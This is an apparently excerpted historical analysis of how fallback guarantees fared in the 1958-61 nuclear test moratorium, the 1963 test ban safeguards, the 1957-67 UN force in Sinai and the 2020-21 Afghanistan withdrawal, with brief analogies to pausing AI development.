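Khrushchev had already told a special meeting at the Kremlin in July that he was ending the moratorium, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected openly. He argued that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security, but he then helped prepare them as ordered.

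American officials had worried mainly about smaller Soviet moves. In April Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether his agencies detected a low-yield Soviet test. Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, imagined the Soviets walking out of the Geneva talks, publicly promising not to test first, and then getting the United Nations to condemn testing before the Americans could start. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* predicted that if the United States resumed testing first, many governments would expect the Soviets to follow.

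The Soviet news agency broadcast the decision to resume testing at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, which was already 31 August in Moscow. American intelligence had learned of it beforehand, and the White House replied by about 9 p.m., according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The first explosion followed on 1 September, less than two days after the broadcast.

In his foreword to Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Foster counted 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (a million tons of TNT). William Ogle was a physicist who had helped to run the American tests. On 30 October the Soviets set off the largest bomb in history, usually put at about 50 megatons, though Foster gives 63.

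On 31 August Betts told the laboratories that secrecy no longer mattered. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked whether the commission could conduct three tests within six weeks. Its staff answered that rushing would use up nearly all the cable and leave too few instruments to learn much from the explosions. Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, also objected that an almost immediate test would support the Soviets' public claim that the Americans had been preparing all along. Responding too fast could therefore make it look as if the United States had acted in bad faith during the pause.

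Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion. "What choice did we have?" he later told his ambassador at the United Nations. He had wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which his officials estimated at about 100 kilotons, but the American test on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons.

The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962. Kennedy's reluctance probably accounts for as much of the eight-month delay as missing equipment does. Foster blamed the equipment. He wrote in the foreword to Ogle that after 1958 the United States had dismantled most of what it needed to test in Nevada and the Pacific, and that the return was "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". But in September 1961 the commission's staff thought they could test in the atmosphere over Nevada within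 weeks and in the Pacific in about three months at the least. Kennedy disliked the idea of more fallout, and he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were still trying for an agreement in early April.

### Would a better fallback have saved the pause?

The Soviet Union was better prepared than the United States, and preparation can help the party that breaks a pause as well as the one that responds. But the Soviet lead did not last. When Kennedy and Macmillan met in Bermuda in December 1961, their experts agreed that the United States was still ahead overall, though the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if the United States did not test in the atmosphere. In July 1962, McNamara still thought the United States was ahead. Being ready to test sooner would have saved Kennedy some embarrassment, but it probably would not have changed the military balance.

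It might have changed Khrushchev's decision if he had acted out of fear of being left behind. The best contemporary evidence on his motives is an American intelligence estimate of 7 September, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). The analysts believed that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected the United States to test soon, which would have let them follow while the Americans took the blame. By July or August it seemed that Washington had not decided on early tests. The Soviets went ahead anyway, at sites they had been preparing for many months.

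The analysts attributed the Soviet tests to military aims, above all work on missile defences, and to a wish to frighten the West over Berlin. Distrust was a less likely motive, since American hesitation should have reassured a government that had paused only because it trusted the others to pause. The analysts wrote within a week of the first explosion and were guessing at discussions in the Kremlin, but Khrushchev's July decision fits their account. The test counts fit it too, since the United States had carried out almost 200 tests to the Soviet Union's 70 or so, and stopping then suited the Americans better.

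Longer notice would have helped the Americans prepare. Rules against preparation might have exposed the Soviet plan, but only if someone could inspect the sites, and the Soviets had spent three years refusing inspection on anything like the scale required. By August 1961 both leaders wanted to test again, and the fallback affected little except who went first and how long the other took to follow.

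### The safeguards of 1963

In response to the first Soviet explosions, Kennedy and Macmillan offered on 3 September 1961 to ban only atmospheric tests, which each country could detect from outside without inspectors. Khrushchev refused. In August 1962 they presented two drafts together, a complete ban with inspections and a limited one as a fallback, and he refused both. Together the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

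The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and once Khrushchev had accepted that underground tests could continue. The treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. A party could leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

Kennedy still needed the Senate's approval, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. They had argued in April that only testing in every environment would keep the United States ahead. In return for their support, the administration accepted four safeguards: an active underground test programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of foreign tests. According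 to the State Department's *August 1963*, the chiefs listed their concerns on 12 August and endorsed ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Safeguard C, the safeguard on atmospheric tests, avoided the problem Betts had faced in 1961. He had been trying to rebuild a testing capability during negotiations, when any new digging in the desert could look like a decision to resume testing. The preparations under Safeguard C were public and had been part of the bargain from the beginning, so continuing them did not signal a change in American intentions.

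Keeping the money and the skills in place for decades was harder. The head of the Safeguard C programme suggested writing the history that became Ogle's book, so that anyone who had to restart atmospheric testing could learn from the last attempt. By 1985 nobody had needed the capability to do so in the 22 years since the treaty, and Foster wrote in the book's foreword that the underground tests then under way sustained only a small fraction of it.

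Whether Safeguard C helped keep the treaty stable is debatable. Foster thought the Soviets could prepare secretly while the United States held back, so an unready America risked a second surprise. On this view, readiness protects the treaty by making a surprise less rewarding. But the Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing as American readiness declined.

A simpler explanation is that neither side had much reason to leave the treaty, because both could keep testing underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The safeguards clearly helped to get the treaty ratified, but evidence that they affected Soviet behaviour is much harder to find.

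### Test declarations in 2025 and 2026

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The current pause therefore depends heavily on national declarations, as the 1958 moratorium did.

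In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. It was not clear whether the president meant explosions, missiles or something else. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, ruled out a return to huge atmospheric tests, according to Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). The following month his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters report in Newsmax, *State Dept*, 2026).

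A presidential directive still requires the United States to stay technically ready for a full nuclear test. But Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that there was no technical need for one, although the president might want one for other reasons. Both points come from *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report of the hearing by the Russian state news agency TASS.

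On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). There is no sign that the experiment had another purpose. But in 1961 Betts used the same kind of research as cover for digging, and a suspicious government may doubt the stated purpose of such work.

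Detection matters here because DiNanno also repeated an accusation that Russia and China have carried out secret underground nuclear explosions, which both countries deny and some experts doubt. If "equal basis" means that the United States may test when others do, then by its own account that condition has already been met. Russia has promised to respond in kind to an American test, so a disputed finding about a very small explosion could end both countries' restraint.

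## The Sinai withdrawal and its guarantees, 1957–1967

In the autumn of 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Israeli troops overran the Sinai peninsula. All three countries then withdrew under international pressure. Israel left last, holding the Gaza Strip and Sharm el-Sheikh until March 1957. Sharm el-Sheikh is at the southern tip of Sinai, beside the Strait of Tiran, which ships must pass through to reach the Gulf of Aqaba and Israel's southern port. Egypt had blockaded the strait before the war. Israel refused to leave without some assurance that the strait would stay open, and it received several such assurances before it withdrew.

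The United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF), a lightly armed peacekeeping force, moved into Gaza and Sharm el-Sheikh as the Israelis left. Egypt consented to its presence on Egyptian soil and kept its own troops out of a buffer zone along the frontier. The bargain was lopsided from the start because Egypt could withdraw its consent by sending a letter, while Israel would have to go to war to recover the territory it had given up.

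### The promises of 1956 and 1957

Egypt feared admitting a foreign force it could not remove, and the first UNEF troops waited in Naples for several days in November 1956 while Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, negotiated. He described the talks in a private memorandum of 5 August 1957, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957). He accepted that Egypt had a sovereign right to ask the force to leave but wanted to make that right awkward to use. He argued with President Gamal Abdel Nasser for seven hours, almost entirely about this, and threatened three times to pull the troops out unless Nasser agreed.

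Egypt declared that it would be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the resolution that had created the force, and the UN declared that it was willing to keep the force there until its task was complete. Hammarskjöld thought this meant that if Egypt asked the force to leave, the matter would go at once to the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. In his view, if the Assembly found the task unfinished and Egypt still insisted that the force leave, Egypt would be breaking an agreement.

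Hammarskjöld left all of this out of the declarations because he was sure Nasser would never sign it. A week after he published the declarations, Egypt's foreign minister told the Assembly that a fire brigade could not claim the right to stay in the house once the fire was out. Hammarskjöld did not contradict him in public.

In November 1956 Israel's representative warned the Assembly that Egypt could prepare for war while the UN force protected it, and then dismiss the force. The UN proposed to station troops on both sides of the line so that Egypt could not remove them all, but Israel refused to have any on its side. It asked instead whether the secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, would notify the Assembly before withdrawing the force from Sharm el-Sheikh. He replied that he would probably inform an advisory committee of member states, which could decide whether to involve the Assembly.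 On 1 March 1957 Golda Meir, Israel's foreign minister, announced that this procedure would prevent "precipitate changes", although Hammarskjöld had not said that it would.

The American promise covered the strait. In his *Aide-memoire from Secretary of State Dulles to Ambassador Eban*, dated 11 February 1957, John Foster Dulles wrote that the gulf contained international waters and that no nation had the right to prevent "free and innocent passage" there. The United States was prepared to exercise the right of passage for its own ships and to join others in getting it generally recognised. Other maritime states made similar statements. Dulles did not say what would happen if Egypt stopped a ship, or make clear which ships he meant. Six days later Abba Eban, Israel's ambassador, told him he assumed that a vessel's conduct mattered, whatever its flag or cargo, according to the Office of the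 Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Secretary Dulles' Residence, Washington, February 17, 1957*.

Later accounts have exaggerated the promise. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1967 Arab-Israeli War* states that President Eisenhower had promised to treat a closure of the strait as an act of war, but the commitment in the aide-memoire was much weaker.

Meir added the last part of the fallback in her speech of 1 March. She said Israel would regard any use of force against its ships in the strait as an attack and would be entitled to defend itself. Israel could carry out this threat alone, whereas every other part of the fallback depended on Egypt continuing to consent, the Assembly meeting, or foreign navies sailing.

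### Egypt dismisses the force

The arrangement kept the frontier fairly quiet for ten years. In mid-May 1967 the Soviet Union warned Egypt and Syria that Israel was about to attack Syria. According to the US State Department, American intelligence indicated that this was untrue, but Nasser put his forces on alert and sent troops into Sinai. U Thant, Hammarskjöld's successor as secretary-general, described what followed almost hour by hour in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967).

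At 10 p.m. on 16 May, an Egyptian brigadier in Gaza handed General Rikhye, UNEF's commander, a letter asking him to withdraw his troops from their posts along the border. The brigadier added that Egypt had to have Sharm el-Sheikh and El Sabha, a post in Sinai, that same night. Rikhye answered that he took orders only from the secretary-general.

Within hours Thant told Egypt's ambassador in New York that any such request had to come from the Egyptian government. He said he would also treat a request for a partial or temporary withdrawal as a request for a complete one, because peacekeepers could not stand aside while two armies resumed fighting. If Egypt withdrew its consent, he would remove the whole force.

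On 17 May Egyptian soldiers occupied the post at El Sabha, which left two camps of Yugoslav peacekeepers behind the Egyptian lines. Egypt gave the Yugoslavs 24 hours to leave Sinai and about 48 to leave Sharm el-Sheikh. That afternoon Thant met representatives of the countries that had supplied troops. Two countries doubted it was wise to give in to such a demand and suggested going to the Assembly, while two others thought Egypt was within its rights. Thant then handed the Egyptian ambassador a reminder of the good-faith declaration.

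By the morning of 18 May, Egyptian troops were pushing sentries out of other posts. Egyptian officers arrived at Sharm el-Sheikh to take over the camp and demanded an answer within 15 minutes. In New York, Thant asked Israel's ambassador whether the force could move to the Israeli side of the line, and the ambassador called the idea entirely unacceptable. Egypt's formal request arrived at noon. Thant wanted to appeal to Nasser to reconsider, but the Egyptian foreign minister advised him not to, saying he would meet a stern rebuff. The advisory committee met at five o'clock. It could have called for a meeting of the Assembly, but nobody proposed this. At about seven, Thant accepted Egypt's request.

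The UN force was already set to lose nearly half its troops. Two governments had told Secretary-General U Thant that they would bring their soldiers home. He did not name them, but they were India and Yugoslavia, which together supplied 1,557 of the 3,378 troops.

Thant left for Cairo on 22 May. While he was on his way, Nasser announced that he was closing the strait to Israeli ships. He told Thant he had decided this some time before and had thought it better to announce it before the visit than after.

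### Could Thant have refused?

According to State Department records, President Johnson complained on 23 May of the "hurried withdrawal" of the force, and after the war many people blamed Thant for it. Their best evidence was Hammarskjöld's memorandum. He had given a copy to Ernest Gross, an American consultant, who passed it to a colleague at the American Society of International Law when the controversy began. *Secret Document on U.N. Forces in Egypt Reveals Withdrawal Was Premature*, by the news agency JTA, reported that Hammarskjöld had felt obliged to leave a history of the negotiations in the UN's files. Thant replied that the files did not contain it, and that neither the Assembly nor the advisory committee had ever heard of it. JTA's *Thant Mum on the Document Egyptians Claim Lack of Knowledge* reported that Egypt also claimed not to know of the memorandum and denied that such a paper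 could bind it.

The most valuable part of the deal for Israel was Hammarskjöld's understanding of it. He shared that understanding with almost none of the people who would have to apply it, and he died in 1961.

Thant also argued on legal grounds that the good-faith declaration dated from November 1956, when the force's task was to supervise a ceasefire and the departure of the invading armies. The UN added the buffer zone and Sharm el-Sheikh to the force's duties only in February 1957, and Egypt had never promised to let it finish that job. The argument is legalistic but hard to fault, and even the memorandum calls Egypt's right to request a withdrawal "undisputed".

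His practical argument was stronger. He had about 1,800 men to police 295 miles of line, and only 32 of those men were at Sharm el-Sheikh. They carried light weapons, which they could use only in self-defence, and Egypt could have cut off their supplies. Once the Egyptian army had moved up to the frontier, the peacekeepers no longer had a buffer zone to occupy.

Some critics also fault Thant for refusing a partial withdrawal, which may have pushed Nasser further than he meant to go. Once the UN left Sharm el-Sheikh, Nasser was under political pressure to close the strait. But the Egyptian brigadier had demanded Sharm el-Sheikh by name before Thant said anything, so it is hard to believe that Egypt wanted only the border posts.

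U Thant's speed is easier to criticise than his decision. On 18 May he raised the possibility of going to Cairo, and Egypt said he would be welcome as soon as possible. That evening he accepted Egypt's request to withdraw the force, four days before he left for Cairo. He could have waited to answer until after the trip. He could also have asked the General Assembly for its view, although he pointed out that its next regular session was four months away and that 82 countries would have had to vote to put the question before the special session then sitting. These steps might have gained him a week or two, but the force would still have had to leave.

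### A declaration in search of a fleet

With the peacekeepers gone and the strait closed, Israel turned to the American promise. Within days, Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, cited it in his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Rostow)* to Israel's ambassador, Avraham Harman. But he also wrote that the policy on the gulf was the one in Johnson's letters to the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, the first of which was a few days old. Dulles was dead and Eisenhower had left office, so their successors would decide what the promise meant in practice.

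On 23 May Johnson called the gulf an international waterway and the blockade illegal. The next day British and American officials discussed a British plan in two stages. First, as many maritime nations as possible would sign a declaration that ships of every country could use the strait. If Egypt still turned ships away, a group of warships would escort a merchant vessel through. This second stage became known as Operation Red Sea Regatta.

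Eban, by now Israel's foreign minister, met Johnson on 26 May. Johnson told him twice, "Israel will not be alone unless it decides to go it alone." He also said he could do nothing without the support of Congress, which was already uneasy about the war in Vietnam. The State Department was still drafting a resolution for Congress that day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume XIX*.

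The Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for a plan that could work within about a week, replied on 27 May that every option carried serious risks and could set off a full-scale war. They thought Egypt would very probably attack the escort, and that American destroyers could not outgun the shore batteries. They could not assemble a balanced task force before 20 June. In his *Memorandum From the Acting Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs*, Townsend Hoopes found the paper too gloomy but agreed that the ships already in the Red Sea were weak. He also listed questions that nobody had answered: whose merchant ship would make the voyage, whether it would have an escort, and what the United States would do if Egypt fired on it or blocked it without firing.

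McNamara, still secretary of defense, noted on his copy the risk that Arab governments would nationalise oil companies, close the Suez Canal and shut American ships out of their ports. The CIA's *Implications in the Moslem World of Forcing the Strait of Tiran* (1967) warned on 1 June that the United States could expect no sympathy from Arabs if it used force there, because most of them believed that it controlled Israel.

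Even the friendlier conversations showed how little anyone had prepared. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*, Rostow told Harman that the escort would be there "merely to show flag" and that the Sixth Fleet, in the Mediterranean, would be the real guarantee of its safety. The United States had promised a decade earlier to uphold Israeli traffic through the strait but did not know how much there was, and Rostow asked Harman how many Israeli ships had passed through in the last five years.

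Washington was slow to find signatories. It had hoped the French, Italians and Scandinavians, among others, would sign, but it did not send a draft declaration to its embassies until 31 May. Israel agreed to sign. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, then indicated that the declaration might not cover ships flying the Israeli flag, according to JTA's *Israel to Sign Anglo-American Declaration on Free Passage of Ships Through Ababa*. Eban had tried to settle this point with Dulles in 1957.

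Signing a declaration was also much easier than sending a warship. In the *Letter From President Johnson to Prime Minister Eshkol* of 3 June, Johnson admitted that some maritime powers would probably not join a naval force until the UN had exhausted its own procedures. Britain and the United States were trying to recruit a coalition during a crisis, as some NATO allies would when the Americans left Afghanistan in 2021, and the countries they approached had no obligation to join.

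### The attack of 5 June

Israel was losing patience faster than the planning advanced. Its cabinet had agreed on 28 May to postpone military action, and Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow, Eugene's brother, came to believe that Eshkol would wait two weeks. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Prewar Crisis, May 15–June 4, 1967*, Harold Saunders, who worked for Walt, later warned that they might have read too much into what an Israeli diplomat had told them. Any such commitment, if it ran from the cabinet's decision, would have expired on 11 June, nine days before the Joint Chiefs could have had a balanced force ready. Britain's right to fit bigger naval guns had similarly come too late.

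The Joint Chiefs produced a second paper on 2 June, this one assuming that they had more time. A working group on military plans sent its own study, still marked as preliminary, to the officials managing the crisis on 4 June. McNamara saw it on 5 June, after Israel had attacked.

Israel at first claimed that Egyptian forces had moved against it that morning. Saunders later wrote that it soon became clear the Israelis had launched "a pre-emptive strike, pure and simple" (quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*). The Israelis crippled the Egyptian air force on the first day and took Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights within six days.

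The war also disrupted UNEF's own evacuation plan, which had assumed several weeks of peace and the use of Egyptian ports. Apart from the Canadians, nearly all its troops were still in the area. Fourteen Indians and a Brazilian died, some of them when Israeli aircraft strafed a convoy. The rest left by sea in the following week, most through the Israeli port of Ashdod.

Some evidence suggests that a fleet with a sailing date would have delayed the attack. Eban said the cabinet had postponed action on 28 May largely because of what he had heard in Washington, even though he had heard only a statement of intent. If the maritime powers had agreed in 1957 on who would supply ships and what those ships could do, Johnson could have offered him much more.

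But by June the strait was only part of the problem. A naval escort could have taken a freighter to Israel's southern port, but Egyptian troops would still have been on the frontier, where the Israelis said they expected an attack at any moment. American intelligence did not expect one, but an American envoy in Cairo concluded that Nasser would not back down over the strait. A better naval plan might therefore have given diplomats a few more weeks, but there was no obvious settlement for them to reach.

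The United States also had less and less reason to honour its promise. American intelligence judged Israel to be decisively stronger than its neighbours, so Johnson could expect it to win without help. Forcing the strait open would endanger American ships, oil interests and relations with the Arab world, whereas doing nothing would probably do him little harm. The editor of the State Department's records found no evidence that he gave Israel permission to attack. But the Israelis could see that the naval plan was making no progress, and they may well have concluded that Washington would not be greatly upset if they stopped waiting.

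## The coalition withdrawal from Afghanistan, 2020–2021

In 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban, the Islamist movement the coalition was fighting, to withdraw all American and allied troops from Afghanistan. They had been there for more than eighteen years. The coalition had several plans for what might go wrong afterwards, but nearly all of them relied on American troops, aircraft or contractors that were leaving.

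Zalmay Khalilzad, the American envoy, and Abdul Ghani Baradar, a Taliban leader, signed the agreement in Doha, Qatar, on 29 February. Nobody signed for the Afghan government or for the allies whose troops the United States promised to withdraw.

The U.S.-Taliban deal divided the withdrawal into two stages, according to the text that the American ambassador to the UN sent to the Security Council (Craft, 2020, *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative*). Within 135 days, the United States would cut its force from about 13,000 (PBS, 2020, *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal*) to 8,600, and its allies would reduce theirs in proportion. Everyone else, including soldiers, trainers, advisers, private security contractors and support staff, would leave over the next nine and a half months, by about 1 May 2021.

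In return, the Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda or anyone else use Afghan soil to threaten the United States or its allies. They agreed not to host groups that posed such a threat or let them recruit, train or raise money, and they agreed to start talks with other Afghans on 10 March. A ceasefire was only an agenda item for those talks, so a Taliban offensive against the Afghan government would not break any explicit promise in the published text.

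The agreement's preamble mentioned "enforcement mechanisms", but the rest of the text provided for no inspectors, no one to judge compliance and no procedure for halting the withdrawal. The two sides also agreed to secret annexes, which may have contained more detail.

Leaving out the Afghan government caused problems immediately. The agreement called for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners by 10 March, but the Afghan government was holding them and had promised the Taliban nothing. On the day of the signing, it had only issued a declaration with the United States acknowledging the deal (PA-X's *Joint Declaration between the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan and the United States*, 2020). The talks between Afghans began six months late.

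### Leaving together

The allies had gone into Afghanistan together, and NATO's rule was that they would adjust their forces together and leave together. The rule reassured governments that feared being the last to leave, and it discouraged any of them from leaving early. By NATO's count in February 2021, allied and partner troops outnumbered American troops by almost three to one.

| Country | Troops in the NATO mission, February 2021 |
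|---|---|
| United States | 2,500 |
| Germany | 1,300 |
| Italy | 895 |
| Georgia (a partner, not a member) | 860 |
| United Kingdom | 750 |
| Romania | 619 |
| Turkey | 600 |
| All others | about 2,070 |
| Total | 9,592 |

These numbers gave the allies little say, because they relied on the Americans for air support, helicopters to evacuate the wounded and much of their transport. The mission could have survived the loss of almost any member except the United States, whereas in the five-party example at the start, any one party's refusal could break the pause. On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that American troops would leave by 11 September, and the NATO allies agreed the same day to start withdrawing by 1 May.

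### Conditions on the withdrawal

The main fallback was to make the second stage of the withdrawal depend on Taliban "commitment and action" on their promises. The troop cuts in the first 135 days were unconditional.

UN monitors reported in 2020 that the Taliban were still close to al-Qaeda. President Trump nevertheless continued the withdrawal, cutting the force to 2,500 by January 2021, well ahead of schedule. The U.S. Department of State's *After Action Review on Afghanistan* (2022) found that his administration left office without settling how to meet the May deadline or keep an embassy open afterwards.

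Biden could have declared the Taliban in breach and stayed. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later told the Senate they had advised keeping about 2,500 troops. Biden decided to leave, and in his memoir he writes that he would do the same again, according to Khaama Press' *Biden memoir says he was told Kabul would hold six months*. Both presidents wanted to get out, so neither had much use for a right to stay. Like the threat to resume in Gan's model of an AI pause, the condition depended on the will to enforce it, and the Taliban could probably see that this will was weak.

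The schedule itself also did damage. McKenzie told Congress that the agreement had a "really pernicious effect" on the Afghan government and army because it set a date for the end of all assistance, Daily Sabah reported. Fixed dates help parties who want the same thing but cannot be sure of each other's messages. In this case, the Taliban also knew the date and only had to wait for it.

The Afghan government does not seem to have believed the withdrawal date. *Afghan government didn't think US would actually leave, report finds* (Myers, 2022) reports this as a finding of SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. According to WLRN (2022), President Ashraf Ghani's inner circle had dismissed an early warning of the withdrawal.

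### Plans to carry on without the Americans

Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, asked other countries whether they would stay on in a force without the United States, but no such force was formed. He said in August 2021 that almost none of the NATO members he approached had been interested, and that some governments were willing but their parliaments were not. The failure looks partly like an assurance problem, since no government wanted to commit before the others did. But even a firm promise from every ally would not have replaced the American aircraft.

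Turkey offered to guard and run Kabul's international airport, which embassies needed to stay open. It already had troops there, and it asked the United States for money, logistics and diplomatic support. In July the Taliban warned that they would treat any remaining foreign troops as occupiers. The plan depended on a friendly government still holding the city around the airport, and Turkey dropped it when Kabul fell.

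The United States also planned to leave some soldiers behind to protect its embassy, but by the time Kabul fell, it had not settled the details or established how large a force the Taliban would accept.

Washington also promised to keep funding the Afghan army and air force, and to have contractors outside the country help Afghan mechanics by video or repair aircraft abroad. This was a poor substitute for contractors in Afghanistan. A former American commander told SIGAR that when the contractors left, "it was like we pulled all the sticks out of the Jenga pile" (The Washington Times, 2022).

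The loss of maintenance also affected troops at the front. The Afghan army could not move its stockpiles by road fast enough, so it depended on a small air force to deliver them, which in turn depended on the contractors. According to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), units complained that they lacked enough ammunition, food and water to keep fighting. WLRN reported that Afghan officials had realised only four months before the withdrawal that their forces had "no logistics and supply capability".

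American spending had not made the Afghan forces self-sufficient. A former SIGAR analyst quoted in TRT World's *What Afghanistan reveals about America's unfinished wars* said that 60% of American reconstruction spending went to security, and that 91% of that went to sustaining the Afghan army and police. The Doha agreement then required the coalition to remove the people who kept the equipment working, which ruled out the most useful form of continued support.

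### From Bagram to Abbey Gate

The American military left quickly to reduce the danger to its own troops. In early July it handed over Bagram, its largest air base, which left Kabul's airport as the only way to fly out a large number of people. By then most of the allied troops had gone as well. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, later told the Senate that holding Bagram would have taken up to 5,000 troops, twice as many as the United States had in the country when Biden decided to leave.

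American officials repeatedly shortened their estimates of how long the Afghan government would last. In June the press reported an intelligence assessment that it could fall within six months of the withdrawal. On 8 July Biden said it was "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would take over the whole country. On 11 August officials cited newer estimates that Kabul might fall within 90 days, but the city fell four days later.

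Ghani fled on 15 August, the same day the Taliban entered the capital. The embassy's security staff had a three-day plan for closing the building but carried it out in under 24 hours, leaving as looters came over the walls. According to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Freedom's Sentinel* (2021), the Defense Department did not change its mission to evacuating civilians until that month, when the government's fall became imminent.

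Thousands of American soldiers flew in to hold the airport. In just over two weeks, the United States and its partners flew out roughly 125,000 people, nearly 6,000 of them private American citizens. On 26 August, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State attacked the crowd at the airport's Abbey Gate. He killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghan civilians, according to Khaama Press' *ISIS Kabul Airport Attack Anniversary* (2026). The last American troops left on 30 August.

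Even the allies' evacuations depended on the Americans. Britain flew out about 15,000 people, but it could not hold the airport alone. On 24 August Prime Minister Boris Johnson and other leaders asked Biden to keep American troops there beyond the end of the month. He refused, so the British had to finish their evacuation before the Americans left.

### Preparing without causing a panic

The State Department's reviewers concluded that officials held back on preparations partly because they feared the signal these would send. Sending embassy staff home or speeding up the departure of at-risk Afghans might suggest that the United States had lost confidence in the Afghan government, and help bring it down. American officials had faced a similar problem when they prepared for nuclear tests in 1961.

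The fear was reasonable, because an Afghan soldier had little reason to keep fighting if everyone else was about to surrender. An evacuation is public, so each soldier would learn that the Americans expected defeat and that his comrades had learned it too. Ghani's government shared this worry. Biden said the day after Kabul fell that the government had discouraged a mass exodus for fear of a "crisis of confidence".

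But SIGAR found in May 2022 that the Doha agreement and Biden's withdrawal announcement in April 2021 had already destroyed the morale of the Afghan forces. An earlier evacuation might have made things somewhat worse, but by July there was little confidence left to protect. According to a transcript Reuters obtained, Ghani told Biden on 23 July that he was facing a full-scale invasion, and Biden wanted him to make the war look like it was going better, "whether it is true or not".

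Keeping up appearances hampered preparations for an evacuation. The embassy went ahead with its usual summer change of staff, so the head of its consular section and its senior security officer had been in Kabul for only weeks or days when the city fell. Officials had not decided which Afghans to evacuate or where to take them. A programme of special visas for Afghans who had worked for the United States already had a large backlog in February 2020, and the Trump administration made no high-level effort to clear it. The Biden administration speeded up the programme, but a task force got only 1,962 applicants and relatives out in late July and early August.

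The reviewers recommended making evacuation planning routine. American embassies already file a regular report estimating how many people they might have to evacuate, and nobody takes it as a sign that an evacuation is near. If the embassy in Kabul had rehearsed an evacuation every few months from 2020, the Taliban would have learned very little from another rehearsal in July 2021. This approach would work less well for the evacuation itself, because no one can routinely fly out tens of thousands of people.

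### Who was in charge, and who was to blame

The military had been planning an evacuation with the embassy for some time, but it was unclear who was leading the State Department's part. The department did not set up a broad task force as the situation worsened in late July, and its reviewers thought that one senior official should have overseen the whole response. They also found that senior officials under both presidents had thought too little about worst cases and how quickly they might happen. For most of the period, the department believed that security in Kabul would hold for at least several months.

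The review is limited as evidence because the department was examining itself and had told the team not to judge the presidents' decisions. The department also released only 24 of the 85 pages, according to JURIST's *US State Department releases report on US withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2023).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee split along party lines, and in September 2024 its Republican majority blamed Biden. They argued that he was determined to leave whatever the consequences, that the Taliban's breaches had released him from the Doha agreement, and that his administration put appearances ahead of the safety of its staff. They also criticised the State Department for not requesting a military evacuation until Kabul was falling. Milley and McKenzie had told the committee in spring 2024 that the request came too late.

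The committee's Democrats replied that Trump had made the deal, taken pressure off the Taliban and left only 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. They argued that Biden could have reversed the withdrawal only by sending many more Americans to fight. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that the Biden administration had also cited the agreement as part of its reason for leaving.

Much of this dispute depends on whether 2,500 troops could have stayed safely after May 2021. The Taliban had largely avoided attacking American forces since the agreement, so the calm of 2020 is weak evidence of what would have happened if the United States had abandoned the deadline altogether. The Republicans are right that the agreement's text gave Biden grounds to stop the withdrawal, but stopping it would probably have meant more fighting, as the Democrats argue, with a force that Trump had already made too small for it.

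In May 2022 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found that the Foreign Office had no plan for evacuating Afghans who had helped Britain without working for it directly, although it had known for 18 months that an evacuation might be necessary. The department's most senior civil servant stayed on leave until the civilian evacuation was over. Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary when Kabul fell, had told the committee that, in the government's main assessment, the city was unlikely to fall in 2021. Britain could have drawn up its own lists of people to evacuate, even though it could not have changed the American decision.

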